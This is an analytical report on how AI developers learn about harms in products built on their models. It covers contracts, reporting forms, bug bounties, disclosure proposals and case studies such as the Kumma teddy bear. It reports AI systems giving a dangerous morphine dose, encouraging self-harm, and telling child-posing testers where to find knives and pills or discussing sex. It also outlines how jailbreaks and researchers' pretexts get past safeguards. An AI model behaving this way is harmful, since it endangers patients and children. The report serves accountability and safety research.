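The strictest rules for ordinary businesses concern high-risk recommendations in eleven areas, such as law, credit, housing and employment. Medicine is one of them, and Anthropic explicitly includes advice on the dose of a medication. Two requirements apply:

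- A qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone acts on it or passes it to someone who might rely on it. This person needs relevant training or experience, a licence where the law demands one, and the authority to change the recommendation. They remain responsible for its accuracy.
- Whoever receives the advice, or is the subject of a decision based on it, must be clearly told that AI helped to produce it.

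The rules don't cover general education, such as explaining how morphine works, or models that apply a fixed formula without any judgment about the patient. Some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim, don't need human review.

Anthropic requires other protections if a machine acts on the model's output without a person's approval. Suppose the medication app controlled a morphine pump. A qualified person would have to be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time, and the pump or a separate controller would have to enforce a maximum dose whatever the model's output. This limit might well protect a patient better than any report to Anthropic, because it works before the injury. If the app only displays a dose, the doctor's judgment is the only protection.

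In the medication example, the patient's family did not know that an app was involved. Under the second requirement, somebody would have to tell them that AI was used. They could then ask the clinic about it, and the clinic could ask the app company.

However, Anthropic says deployers don't have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. Some deployers probably want to keep their choice of model from competitors, and those whose products switch between models might have trouble naming the right one. But a family that knows only that "AI" helped to set the dose won't know to report a problem to Anthropic, and may complain to the wrong company.

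OpenAI's contract makes it even harder to find out which model an app uses. Under the 2025 Services Agreement, neither OpenAI nor its customer may make a public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. An app company that wanted to name the model on its website, so that patients could report problems to the right developer, would have to ask OpenAI first. Permission may be easy to get, though, and coding tools openly list the models they offer.

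Anthropic also requires the maker of a consumer chatbot to tell users that they are talking to AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface, but the maker again doesn't have to name the model. Companies whose products serve minors must follow all applicable laws and the extra guidelines in a separate Anthropic support article. Most of the information that Anthropic makes deployers disclose goes to users and patients, and none of it goes to Anthropic.

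Anthropic invites anyone who thinks an output may be inaccurate, biased or harmful to report it by email or, in some products, with a feedback button. It can warn customers that break its rules, or slow, suspend or end their access. But a deployer that doesn't report an injury it knows about hasn't broken a rule, and faces no penalty under the policy.

### What OpenAI's contract adds

The clauses below come from the May 2025 text of the Services Agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer public version dated January 1, 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI and the General Services Administration agreed on a separate version for US government customers, which repeats the main notice clause word for word.

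That clause requires customers to tell OpenAI promptly if they become aware of unauthorised access to their account or to OpenAI's services. An earlier contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, had a similar clause in slightly different words, and OpenAI has kept this duty through several versions. An app company must therefore tell OpenAI if it learns that someone has stolen its secret key. The clause doesn't apply to the doctor who asked about morphine, because the doctor was authorised to use the app.

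The contract also requires notice of some lawsuits. OpenAI and its customers each agree to indemnify the other, which means covering the other's costs if a third party sues. OpenAI covers customers when someone alleges that its services infringe intellectual property, and its service terms extend this to the text that the API produces, with exceptions. Customers cover OpenAI when someone sues over their applications. The side seeking indemnity must give the other prompt written notice of the lawsuit and help investigate it. In the earlier contract, this help explicitly included preserving and sharing the relevant inputs and outputs. OpenAI had removed that wording by May 2025, but a general duty of reasonable cooperation remains.

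If the app company voluntarily reports a wrong dose, other clauses limit what OpenAI can do with the report. The text that a customer sends and receives is confidential. OpenAI may use it to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but may use it to improve its services only if the customer explicitly agrees. But OpenAI may use feedback about the services however it likes, so it can act on a comment such as "your model ignores kidney function when it suggests a dose". If the company attaches the exchange, it isn't obvious which rule applies, so a careful company would also agree in the email to let OpenAI use the exchange to improve its services.

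Confidentiality also makes it harder to warn others. OpenAI can't simply show the exchange to a second company whose app may be giving the same answer, though it could probably send a general warning that leaves out the customer's information. After suspending a customer for abuse, OpenAI may share information about content that broke the rules if this is reasonably necessary to protect somebody from harm. The contract has no matching exception for a flaw in the model, such as a dangerous answer to an honest question.

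OpenAI also doesn't promise the app company that reporting a problem will achieve anything. It doesn't guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects, and it makes the customer solely responsible for checking whether an output suits the customer's purpose. OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces what a service can do, but that duty doesn't cover errors that other customers have found.

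A deployer may have to disclose more if OpenAI suspends its access, which OpenAI may do to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". The definition includes any use that could reasonably create a "credible risk of harm" to a third party, so an app that repeatedly recommends dangerous doses would probably qualify. OpenAI must try to keep the suspension narrow and to restore access once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem, so the app company would have to explain what went wrong. But OpenAI can't start this process until it learns of the danger, and the company may worry that reporting it will lead to a suspension.

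OpenAI drops some of these terms in the government version. It can't suspend a government customer merely for breaking its policies, and the customer doesn't have to cover OpenAI's costs when someone sues over an application. The customer must still report unauthorised access. Federal agencies may also have to release documents under freedom of information law, and must give OpenAI a chance to object before they release its confidential information. A journalist's request for an agency's records could therefore alert OpenAI to a problem that the agency had no contractual duty to report.

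### The wrong dose under these terms

Suppose the medication app uses OpenAI's API directly, under the 2025 contract. Whether anyone has to send a notice then depends on small details of the case.

| What happens | Who has to tell whom under the contract |
|---|---|
| The doctor follows the wrong dose and the patient ends up in intensive care | Nobody |
| A thief uses the app company's secret key to send requests | The app company must tell OpenAI once it knows |
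| A publisher sues the app company because an answer copied its drug handbook | The app company must tell OpenAI if it wants OpenAI to cover the claim |
| The patient's family sues the app company over the injury | Nobody, because OpenAI's indemnity covers intellectual property and not injuries |
| The family sues OpenAI over the injury | OpenAI must tell the app company if it wants the app company to cover the claim |

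So OpenAI would hear promptly about a copied paragraph, while a patient's injury could reach court without the app company having to mention it. In the last case, the developer notifies the deployer. Under the contract, each side has to report the events it wants the other to pay for.

The patient can't use the contract to demand a report either. The contract gives rights only to OpenAI and its customer, which excludes the patient, and also the clinic unless the clinic is the customer.

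OpenAI might at least know that the app company works in medicine. Customers must sign a healthcare addendum before they process health information that US privacy law protects. If the app sends identifiable patient records, OpenAI can identify the company as a healthcare customer from its signature. OpenAI could use its list of signatories to send a safety warning or ask a question. A company whose app removes the identifying details may not need the addendum, so it could be missing from the list.

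The rules on acceptable medical use don't help much. According to OpenAI's service terms, its services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", and customers who use them in health care are responsible for obeying the law. The app company can still reasonably argue that it did nothing wrong, because a doctor was involved, as OpenAI's usage policies require. Its case would be even clearer under Anthropic's policy, since the doctor reviewed the dose and had the authority to change it.

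Suppose the app company wants to find out whether the model was at fault before it tells anyone. It could ask the model dosing questions about a hundred invented patients with poor kidney function and count the bad answers. OpenAI allows customers to evaluate and benchmark its models but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and doesn't explain in its policies how the two differ. A hundred ordinary dosing questions seem unlikely to cause trouble, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to ask OpenAI first. The company would then have to decide how much to tell OpenAI about the patient.

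If the app company buys Claude through a cloud host instead, Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but the app company's contract may be with the host. Anthropic might have to send any request for information through the host. A notice the app company sends to the host may not reach Anthropic unless the host has its own reason or obligation to pass it on.

Negotiated contracts may require deployers to disclose more than these standard terms do. When an OpenAI order form conflicts with the Services Agreement, the order form prevails, so a hospital chain or a large app company could agree with OpenAI to report injuries within a day. Such contracts are usually private, so it is hard to say how many include such a duty. The public terms are the ones a small company accepts when it clicks "I agree".

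### What the Cursor dispute shows about checking compliance

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over the coding tool Cursor is rare evidence of how much a developer trusts one of its negotiated contracts. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models, and proposed to end access on November 12. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

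OpenAI complained about other businesses belonging to Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, and didn't accuse Cursor of breaking a rule. It had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and praised its team. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The xAI violation was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

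Distillation is hard to detect from an API log because it happens on the customer's computers, after OpenAI has sent its answer. A request for 200 lines of code looks the same whether a programmer wants to run the code or a rival lab wants to train on it. An unusual volume or pattern of requests may expose a careless copier, but a popular coding tool already sends an enormous number of varied requests. OpenAI had a custom contract with Cursor, as it typically does with large partners, but the proof it cited of xAI's past wrongdoing was sworn testimony.

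In October, OpenAI spelled out its ban on training rival models in more detail. Its current policies bar customers from using its outputs to write training tasks, score answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban applies even if they do the work for someone else and never train a model themselves. This closes several loopholes, but OpenAI can't see almost all of the uses it prohibits.

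The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI used that right without having to prove a breach. tbreak reported that Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who is now an executive at SpaceX, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". His complaint is understandable, because a deployer may be less willing to show a developer how its product works if the developer can withdraw the model because of who bought the company.

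OpenAI extended access on November 12 instead of cutting it off, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), the deal will also bring OpenAI's Astra models to more developers and businesses. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections around how customers use its models and outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies' teams.

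Perhaps the teams found a way to check what happens to OpenAI's outputs, or to make copying them harder. OpenAI described the protections only in general terms, so it's also possible that both companies simply wanted the business. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Without those models, the tool would have been less useful and OpenAI would have lost a large customer. The companies' leaders had also spent a year fighting in court, so the dispute isn't reliable evidence of how OpenAI would treat an ordinary deployer.

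Even after a complete shutdown, Constantin notes, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys. Each programmer would then have been a direct OpenAI customer with a separate account. OpenAI might have learned more about who was sending the requests, but it would have had no contract with the editor's developer.

The dispute was about copying, which a developer has strong commercial reasons to look for. OpenAI still judged that a custom contract with a large, familiar partner didn't give it enough confidence once the partner changed owners. It has much less evidence when a small app company promises that a licensed professional is appropriately involved in its medical advice. To check that promise, OpenAI would have to know what happens inside the clinic, such as whether a doctor studies the suggested dose or accepts it at a glance.

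## Reports from users, researchers and the public

The doctor, the patient's family and outside researchers can tell the model developer about a wrong dose without waiting for the app company. But their report has to reach the right developer, and then the right team, with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the problem.

### Complaints, abuse, flaws and vulnerabilities

A complaint comes from someone who is unhappy with a product and wants something done about it. An abuse report alleges that someone misused the model or product. A flaw report describes unsafe or unintended behaviour by the model or product itself. A security vulnerability report describes a weakness that would let an attacker access data, accounts or systems without permission.

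| Kind of message | Example from the medication app | What the recipient would normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The patient's daughter asks why her mother got the wrong dose | Investigate and answer her |
| Abuse report | A former employee says the company sells dosing advice to people with no doctor involved | Check the account, then warn or suspend the company |
| Flaw report | A pharmacist shows that the app ignores poor kidney function | Reproduce the error and correct the model or the app |
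| Vulnerability report | A researcher finds that one clinic can open another clinic's patient records | Close the gap before an attacker uses it |

Many messages fit more than one row. Suppose a teenager uses a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, and the character encourages self-harm. A parent finds the conversation and complains to the model's developer. The complaint could also be a report of abuse or of a flaw. If the app company told the model to agree with whatever the user says, the company has probably broken the developer's rules. If the company's instructions were sensible but the model gradually stopped following them during a long conversation, the model has a flaw.

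The parent can't see the app's instructions to the model, so they can't tell whether the app or the model is at fault. The model developer can, if it still has the log. Until it has checked the log, it should investigate both, because suspending one app won't protect users of other companion apps if the model is at fault.

A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is also hard to classify. Suppose a researcher finds one that works in a homework app, a coding assistant and a customer-service chatbot, each built on a different developer's model. The researcher hasn't broken into anything, so many security teams wouldn't call the jailbreak a vulnerability. But it exposes a flaw in all three products, and using it to get instructions for a weapon is abuse.

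Anthropic uses the term "universal jailbreak" for a technique that consistently works across many harmful questions. Whether it works across many products is a separate matter, since a prompt might unlock every forbidden topic in one app or a single topic in fifty. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may have tried it in only one app, and the developer can learn whether it works in others only if someone tests them.

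### Where people can send a report

OpenAI's *Report Content* is a public form for material that may be illegal or break OpenAI's policies. Inside ChatGPT, users can tap the thumbs-down button under an answer and select "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI has similar options for shared conversations, ads and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. People can report a shared conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

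*Report, block, and remove content from Claude* gives the public an email address for safety problems and a form for outputs that may break Anthropic's usage policy or local law. Google has reporting tools inside its AI products, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains. Google has a separate abuse form for products that run on its cloud.

| Route | Can someone harmed by another company's app use it? | What the reporter should supply | Does the reporter hear back? |
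|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public form | Yes, though it works best for content with a link | Links where available; for illegal content, a detailed explanation and the law broken, if possible | OpenAI confirms receipt but doesn't promise to explain the outcome |
| Buttons in OpenAI's products | No | The message or page, and a category | No stated commitment |
| Anthropic's email address and form | Yes, if they know the app uses Claude | For safety problems, enough detail to replicate them | No stated commitment |
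| Tools in Google's products | No | The model, the context and other metadata | No stated commitment |
| Google Cloud's abuse form | Yes, if they know the app runs there | The service and any web or IP addresses, request headers and logs | No stated commitment |

Anthropic's email address is the best channel for reporting the wrong dose, because Anthropic accepts reports of incorrect answers. OpenAI's form fits less well because the answer appeared inside a clinic's app, which has no public link, and the family would have to describe the answer as illegal or against OpenAI's policies. If OpenAI acted, it would notify the "content owner", presumably the app company, which might then first learn of the injury from OpenAI.

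OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how staff handle notices about ChatGPT and several other OpenAI services in the EU. If they find a different violation from the one the user reported, they act on the one they found, which would help the parent who picked the wrong category for the companion app. If they find no breach of the law or OpenAI's terms, they close the report. A wrong dose may well breach neither, so a reviewer who applied this rule to the medication app could close an accurate report of a dangerous flaw.

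Request headers and logs are the useful evidence for a report through Google Cloud's abuse form. A software engineer at an app company could get these in minutes, but a patient's daughter almost certainly couldn't. Google Cloud advises customers whose main business is hosting other companies' content or services to keep their own form or email address for abuse notices. Its examples of abuse include phishing, malware and stolen keys, but Google Cloud doesn't mention bad advice.

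At Microsoft, engineers and cloud customers can open an incident ticket. The clinic is a customer of the app company, not of Microsoft's cloud, so it would depend on the app company to open one. Meta's Llama 4 has open weights, so someone harmed by an app that runs it elsewhere would have to supply all the evidence.

### Twenty reports from a simulated teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's form in September 2025. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, its researchers created a ChatGPT account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. They sometimes told the chatbot that the material was for a presentation, which made it more likely to answer.

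The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through the form. In two weeks they received one reply, a week after reporting. It didn't identify which of the 20 answers it concerned or explain what OpenAI would do about the problem.

This is poor service, especially when a child appears to be reporting material about suicide. But OpenAI didn't necessarily ignore the other 19 reports. They came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so staff may have merged them into a single case. The test also can't show whether OpenAI changed the model afterwards.

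The reporter couldn't tell either, which is itself a problem because someone who gets no answer may not bother to report the next harmful response. The fictional girl also had advantages that a user of another company's app lacks. She knew whose model she was using, and each answer was in an OpenAI account that OpenAI could look up.

### Bug bounties that accept safety flaws

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for problems they find. OpenAI's security programme had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities in the about three years to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month, OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers OpenAI's own products, mainly harmful behaviour by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to get around account restrictions.

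A pharmacist who found the kidney error would fit none of these. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws, case by case, if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. The kidney error leads to harm, but it may not have a specific fix if the model is unreliable at this kind of reasoning. Reproducing the error in ChatGPT would improve the pharmacist's chances, but it might not appear there because ChatGPT doesn't have the app's instructions or drug table.

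When someone reports that an attacker's text can take over a user's agent, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. This threshold is reasonable because reviewers have to be able to repeat the attack, but it would exclude many dangerous flaws if OpenAI applied it more widely. For example, if a model suggested a dangerous dose once in every 100 attempts, an app that answers 50,000 dosing questions a year would give about 500 dangerous answers.

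OpenAI's public programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but the company pays for some through a private one, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled that programme's reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety test. Anthropic's public jailbreak form accepts only universal jailbreaks that reveal information related to biological threats. Anthropic's *Safeguards* also lists a bug bounty for model safety. Neither OpenAI's biology programme nor Anthropic's jailbreak form covers a jailbreak that makes a companion app encourage self-harm.

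*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a bounty for Google's AI products. Google pays up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data. It doesn't pay for reports of jailbreaks or alignment problems, where a model doesn't behave as its makers intended, and asks people to submit those through the product instead. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't the right format for problems with content.

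Google has a point in not paying for jailbreaks, since anyone can produce endless variants of one, and paying for each would reward small changes in wording. But a researcher who finds that a model encourages self-harm in someone else's app gets no reward, and the app doesn't have Google's reporting tool.

### Why an app's users seldom reach the developer

Most people harmed by a third-party product will never use any of these routes. The morphine patient's family doesn't know an app was involved, and the app company doesn't have to name the model inside it. A user who does spot a mistake will naturally complain to the company whose name is on the screen. Even if they find the model developer's form, they may have no copy of the answer and no way to get one. A busy doctor who has already corrected the dose has even less reason to look for the form.

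These losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 people get a harmful answer from an app, and a quarter of them realise that the answer was to blame. If one in five of those people complains to somebody, and one in ten of the complaints reaches the model's developer, the developer receives five reports. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer with five reports can't assume that the problem is rare.

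Published counts of reports don't show how many concern third-party products. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search feature, GPTs, the developer forum and the video tool Sora 1, but not the API. A deployer's customers may have sent the deployer many notices that aren't included in OpenAI's total.

Developers can also search public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of harm caused by AI, largely from news coverage. These databases could alert a developer to an event that nobody reported to it, or show that several apps have had similar failures. But they depend on someone noticing the harm and making it public, so a wrong dose recorded only in a clinic's files would probably be missing. An entry that names only the app would also be hard to connect to a model unless the developer knew that the app's maker was its customer.

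### Problems that people notice and monitors miss

Microsoft's internal records give some idea of how much a company would miss by relying on automatic monitoring. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. They collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents and the same number from other cloud services, and read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand to classify symptoms, causes and fixes.

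| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that automatic monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People reported generative AI incidents almost three times as often as other incidents, and with fewer false alarms than Microsoft's monitors. This was partly because many of the services were new. Nearly 46% were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other kinds of service.

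Some failures are also hard to detect automatically. A monitor that counts failed requests, for example, would record the morphine answer as a success. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned a bad answer without an error message. Most of these involved poor-quality output, and the rest (3.8% of all severe incidents) were malfunctions in the filters that block harmful content. Chen and colleagues say that users often find and report this kind of failure.

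The "people" behind the study's 38% figure include Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, and the study doesn't separate the two. Most of the severe incidents were slow service or failed deployments, and an outage is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer. The figures also leave out anything that nobody reported, and they cover only one company, up to early 2024. The 38% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of AI harms that users report.

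The study also shows why a report without technical details may be hard to use. Faulty processors sometimes made models produce gibberish, which a user would probably blame on the model. Misconfigured settings, bugs and customers' mistakes could also cause strange output. Engineers sometimes solved a problem by advising a customer to change their prompt or switch to a more stable model, which would protect only that customer's users.

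### A standard way to disclose flaws

In 2025, Longpre and co-authors proposed three changes to how outsiders disclose flaws in AI: a standard report, legal protection for good-faith research, and coordination when one flaw affects several developers. Each would remove an obstacle that users or researchers now face when they report a flaw.

With a standard report, the pharmacist would describe the problem once, in a form that any developer could use. The report should include the app's name, whatever the pharmacist knows about the model, version and access route, the exact question and answer, how many times the pharmacist tried it, and how often the dose was wrong. An engineer can learn much more from "wrong in 14 of 100 attempts" than from a screenshot. The pharmacist still couldn't supply the app's hidden instructions, so the developer might have to ask the app company for them.

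Legal protection, often called a safe harbour, is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its products responsibly. It matters because the tests can look like abuse. A researcher who tries a hundred times to make a companion app encourage self-harm could have their account suspended. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to carry out "unsolicited safety testing".

But a developer can only make this promise for itself. If Anthropic permits the tests, the companion app's maker can still object that the researcher broke the app's terms. Similarly, under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, researchers who test agents' connections to outside tools must also follow the terms of the companies that run those tools.

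A researcher who discovers a jailbreak that works on three developers' models currently has to find and complete three different forms. If one developer announces a fix before the others are ready, the announcement may reveal the method while their products are still vulnerable. A coordinator could send the report to all three and agree on a publication date with them, as similar bodies already do for security flaws in ordinary software. It could also tell deployers, some of whom could block the prompt in their own filters while they wait for an improved model.

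There are reasonable objections to each part. Easier reporting would bring in more reports, many of them duplicates or wrong, and chatbots can now write hundreds of convincing ones. Anthropic already reserves the right to stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones. A safe harbour might protect attackers who claim to be researchers after they are caught. A shared list of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals if it leaked, and competitors might learn about each other's weaknesses from it.

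Developers can limit these risks with clear rules, such as a ban on accessing real people's data and a requirement to report promptly. A harder problem is that model failures can't always be fixed the way software bugs can. A programmer can often patch a bug and confirm that it is gone, but retraining a model may only make a bad answer less common, or make a different one more common. Developers would need to agree on how rare a failure must become before they call it fixed, and a wrong drug dose should have to be much rarer than a rude joke.

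Companies have since adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI now pays for reports of some safety flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities, and its two bounty teams can pass reports to each other. It hasn't said that the teams will send reports to other developers or to deployers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has hired a head of vulnerability disclosure. Google's bounty program combines abuse and security problems in one table of rewards, but leaves out the jailbreaks and misbehaviour that a standard flaw report would cover. Coordination between developers seems the least advanced part, although it would matter most for a flaw that appears in many products.

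### What developers disclose about feedback and impact

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, is the best overview of what developers disclose about their reporting routes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond to their scores.

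Seven indicators cover monitoring after release. They measure whether a company discloses a bug bounty, a process for reporting flaws, a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, security incidents, misuse incidents, work with governments, and a way to submit feedback. A company that has a way to submit feedback must also summarise the main kinds it receives to earn that point. The table shows the share of indicators that selected companies met in this area and two related ones.

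| Company | Monitoring after release | Impact | Usage data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 71% | 14% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 57% | 29% | 60% |
| Google | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| Meta | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| IBM | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Writer | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 43% | 29% | 25% |

Microsoft declined to take part in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). According to the index, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

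OpenAI scored much higher for monitoring than for impact. It has told the public a good deal about how to report problems, but very little about which products use its models and who uses them. Even a high impact score wouldn't show that a company knows about harm, because the seven impact indicators cover products, users, large customers, government contracts and benefits, but not the number of injuries or complaints.

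The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), similarly found that impact was the least transparent area and that companies on average met fewer than half of the indicators on feedback. The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 average isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators that year and made several others stricter.

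The index measures what companies disclose, so a developer could score well for a feedback form even if nobody reads the responses. Since 2025, a developer has also been able to earn a point for information it lacks if it says so and names the company that holds it. IBM and Writer, which had the highest scores for usage data, both said they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and what for.

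## How developers found out about harm in third-party products

Public records show who first noticed the problem in six cases since 2021 and, in most of them, how the company that trained the model learned of it. The most complete record is about a teddy bear that an American consumer group tested in 2025.

### The Kumma teddy bear

The Singapore-based company FoloToy sells Kumma, a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside. When a child talks to the bear, FoloToy's software sends the words to a language model, and the speaker plays the answer. The US PIRG Education Fund bought Kumma and three other AI toys to test (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). One toy couldn't hold an internet connection, so the group fully tested only three.

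Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model on FoloToy's website. With GPT-4o, the bear told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the bear also gave kissing tips and, after persistent but simple prompting, explained sexual fetishes in detail. The testers were adults posing as children, so PIRG had found a dangerous flaw but had not documented an injury to a child.

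Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on companies that build children's products on its models. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to "keep minors safe", and said it monitors activity for violations. It also confirmed that nobody under 13 may use its models. Murray and colleagues describe PIRG's question as a general one, so OpenAI may not have known that PIRG had a particular bear in mind.

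PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. By the next day, OpenAI had told the group that it had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). Some later news reports date the suspension a few days after that, which can't be right if PIRG's November 14 statement was accurate. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys while it carried out a safety audit.

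One day is a fast response, but that is measured from publication. The more important delay began when Kumma first gave a child an answer like these, and that date isn't public. In a statement in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI says it monitors every developer on its API to make sure nobody uses its services to harm minors, but doesn't say whether this monitoring had ever flagged FoloToy.

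Monitoring could plausibly have caught the sexual conversations, because the text passed through OpenAI's servers and FoloToy's instructions to the model may well have mentioned a toy. The knife answer would have been much harder to catch. Kumma's answer was to look in a kitchen drawer or a knife block and ask an adult for help, which would be a good answer for someone cooking in a friend's kitchen. FoloToy had the best chance of finding both problems, because it knew it was selling a teddy bear and could have asked the bear the same questions PIRG did.

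The public accounts also mixed up the models. The testers got the detailed steps for lighting a match after selecting a model made by Mistral, a French developer, in place of GPT-4o. But the entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), attributes them to GPT-4o. Landymore attributes the tips on finding knives and pills to Mistral's model, although PIRG got them from GPT-4o. An OpenAI engineer who tried to reproduce the match answer from the OECD's entry would have tested the wrong model, and Mistral's staff might have ignored the entry because it named another developer's model.

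### What happened after the suspension

FoloToy resumed sales in late November after what it called a full week of review and testing. Its website now offered GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, and Landymore reported in a headline that OpenAI had restored the company's access, though neither company had confirmed this. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that it had not restored FoloToy's access, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, as Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

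There are several possible explanations. FoloToy may have advertised a model it didn't use, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Landymore suggests that it may have switched to one of OpenAI's open-weight models, though GPT-5.1 would then be the wrong name for the model. It could also have accessed GPT-5.1 through a cloud host or a reseller. OpenAI could rule out some of these explanations from its own records, which parents comparing toys don't have.

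The March report, PIRG's *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, examined how toymakers get access to models. PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes.

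R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they're making a product for children. OpenAI collected similar information until November 2022, when it stopped registering applications. With such a list, OpenAI could have tested the toys itself. But a toymaker could lie on the form, and a truthful answer helps only if someone at the developer reads it.

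PIRG found more than 20 toys that appeared to run on ChatGPT, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. It also found at least five that claimed to use Google's Gemini, although Google says developers may not use its AI in products for minors. These claims come from toy sellers, some of whom may name a well-known model that their toys don't use. But anyone can find the claims with a search engine, so Google could have looked for them without reading any conversations.

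Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that by November 2026, when PIRG tested Kumma again, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. FoloToy may have strengthened its own filters, changed models, or both. If OpenAI had indeed permanently cut off FoloToy, the improvement can't be due to a correction OpenAI made in response to the report.

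### A bunny that OpenAI had to look for

In December 2025, a month after its first report, PIRG found a second toy that discussed sexual topics. Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* covers the toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which reportedly ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI was still investigating whether the toy used its API when a reporter asked the company about it.

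A developer can read about a harmful product in the news and still not know whether the product uses its model. In FoloToy's case, OpenAI found an account to suspend almost immediately. Alilo, by contrast, might have bought its chatbot from another firm that held the account, or it might have been wrong about which model it used. The ID of a single response might have shown whether the model was OpenAI's.

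Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a rigorous review. A year later the bunny failed again, giving PIRG's testers sexually explicit advice and telling them where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. PIRG concluded that any fixes Alilo had made weren't enough. Alilo may have changed models in the meantime, so the second failure doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about the problem and didn't act.

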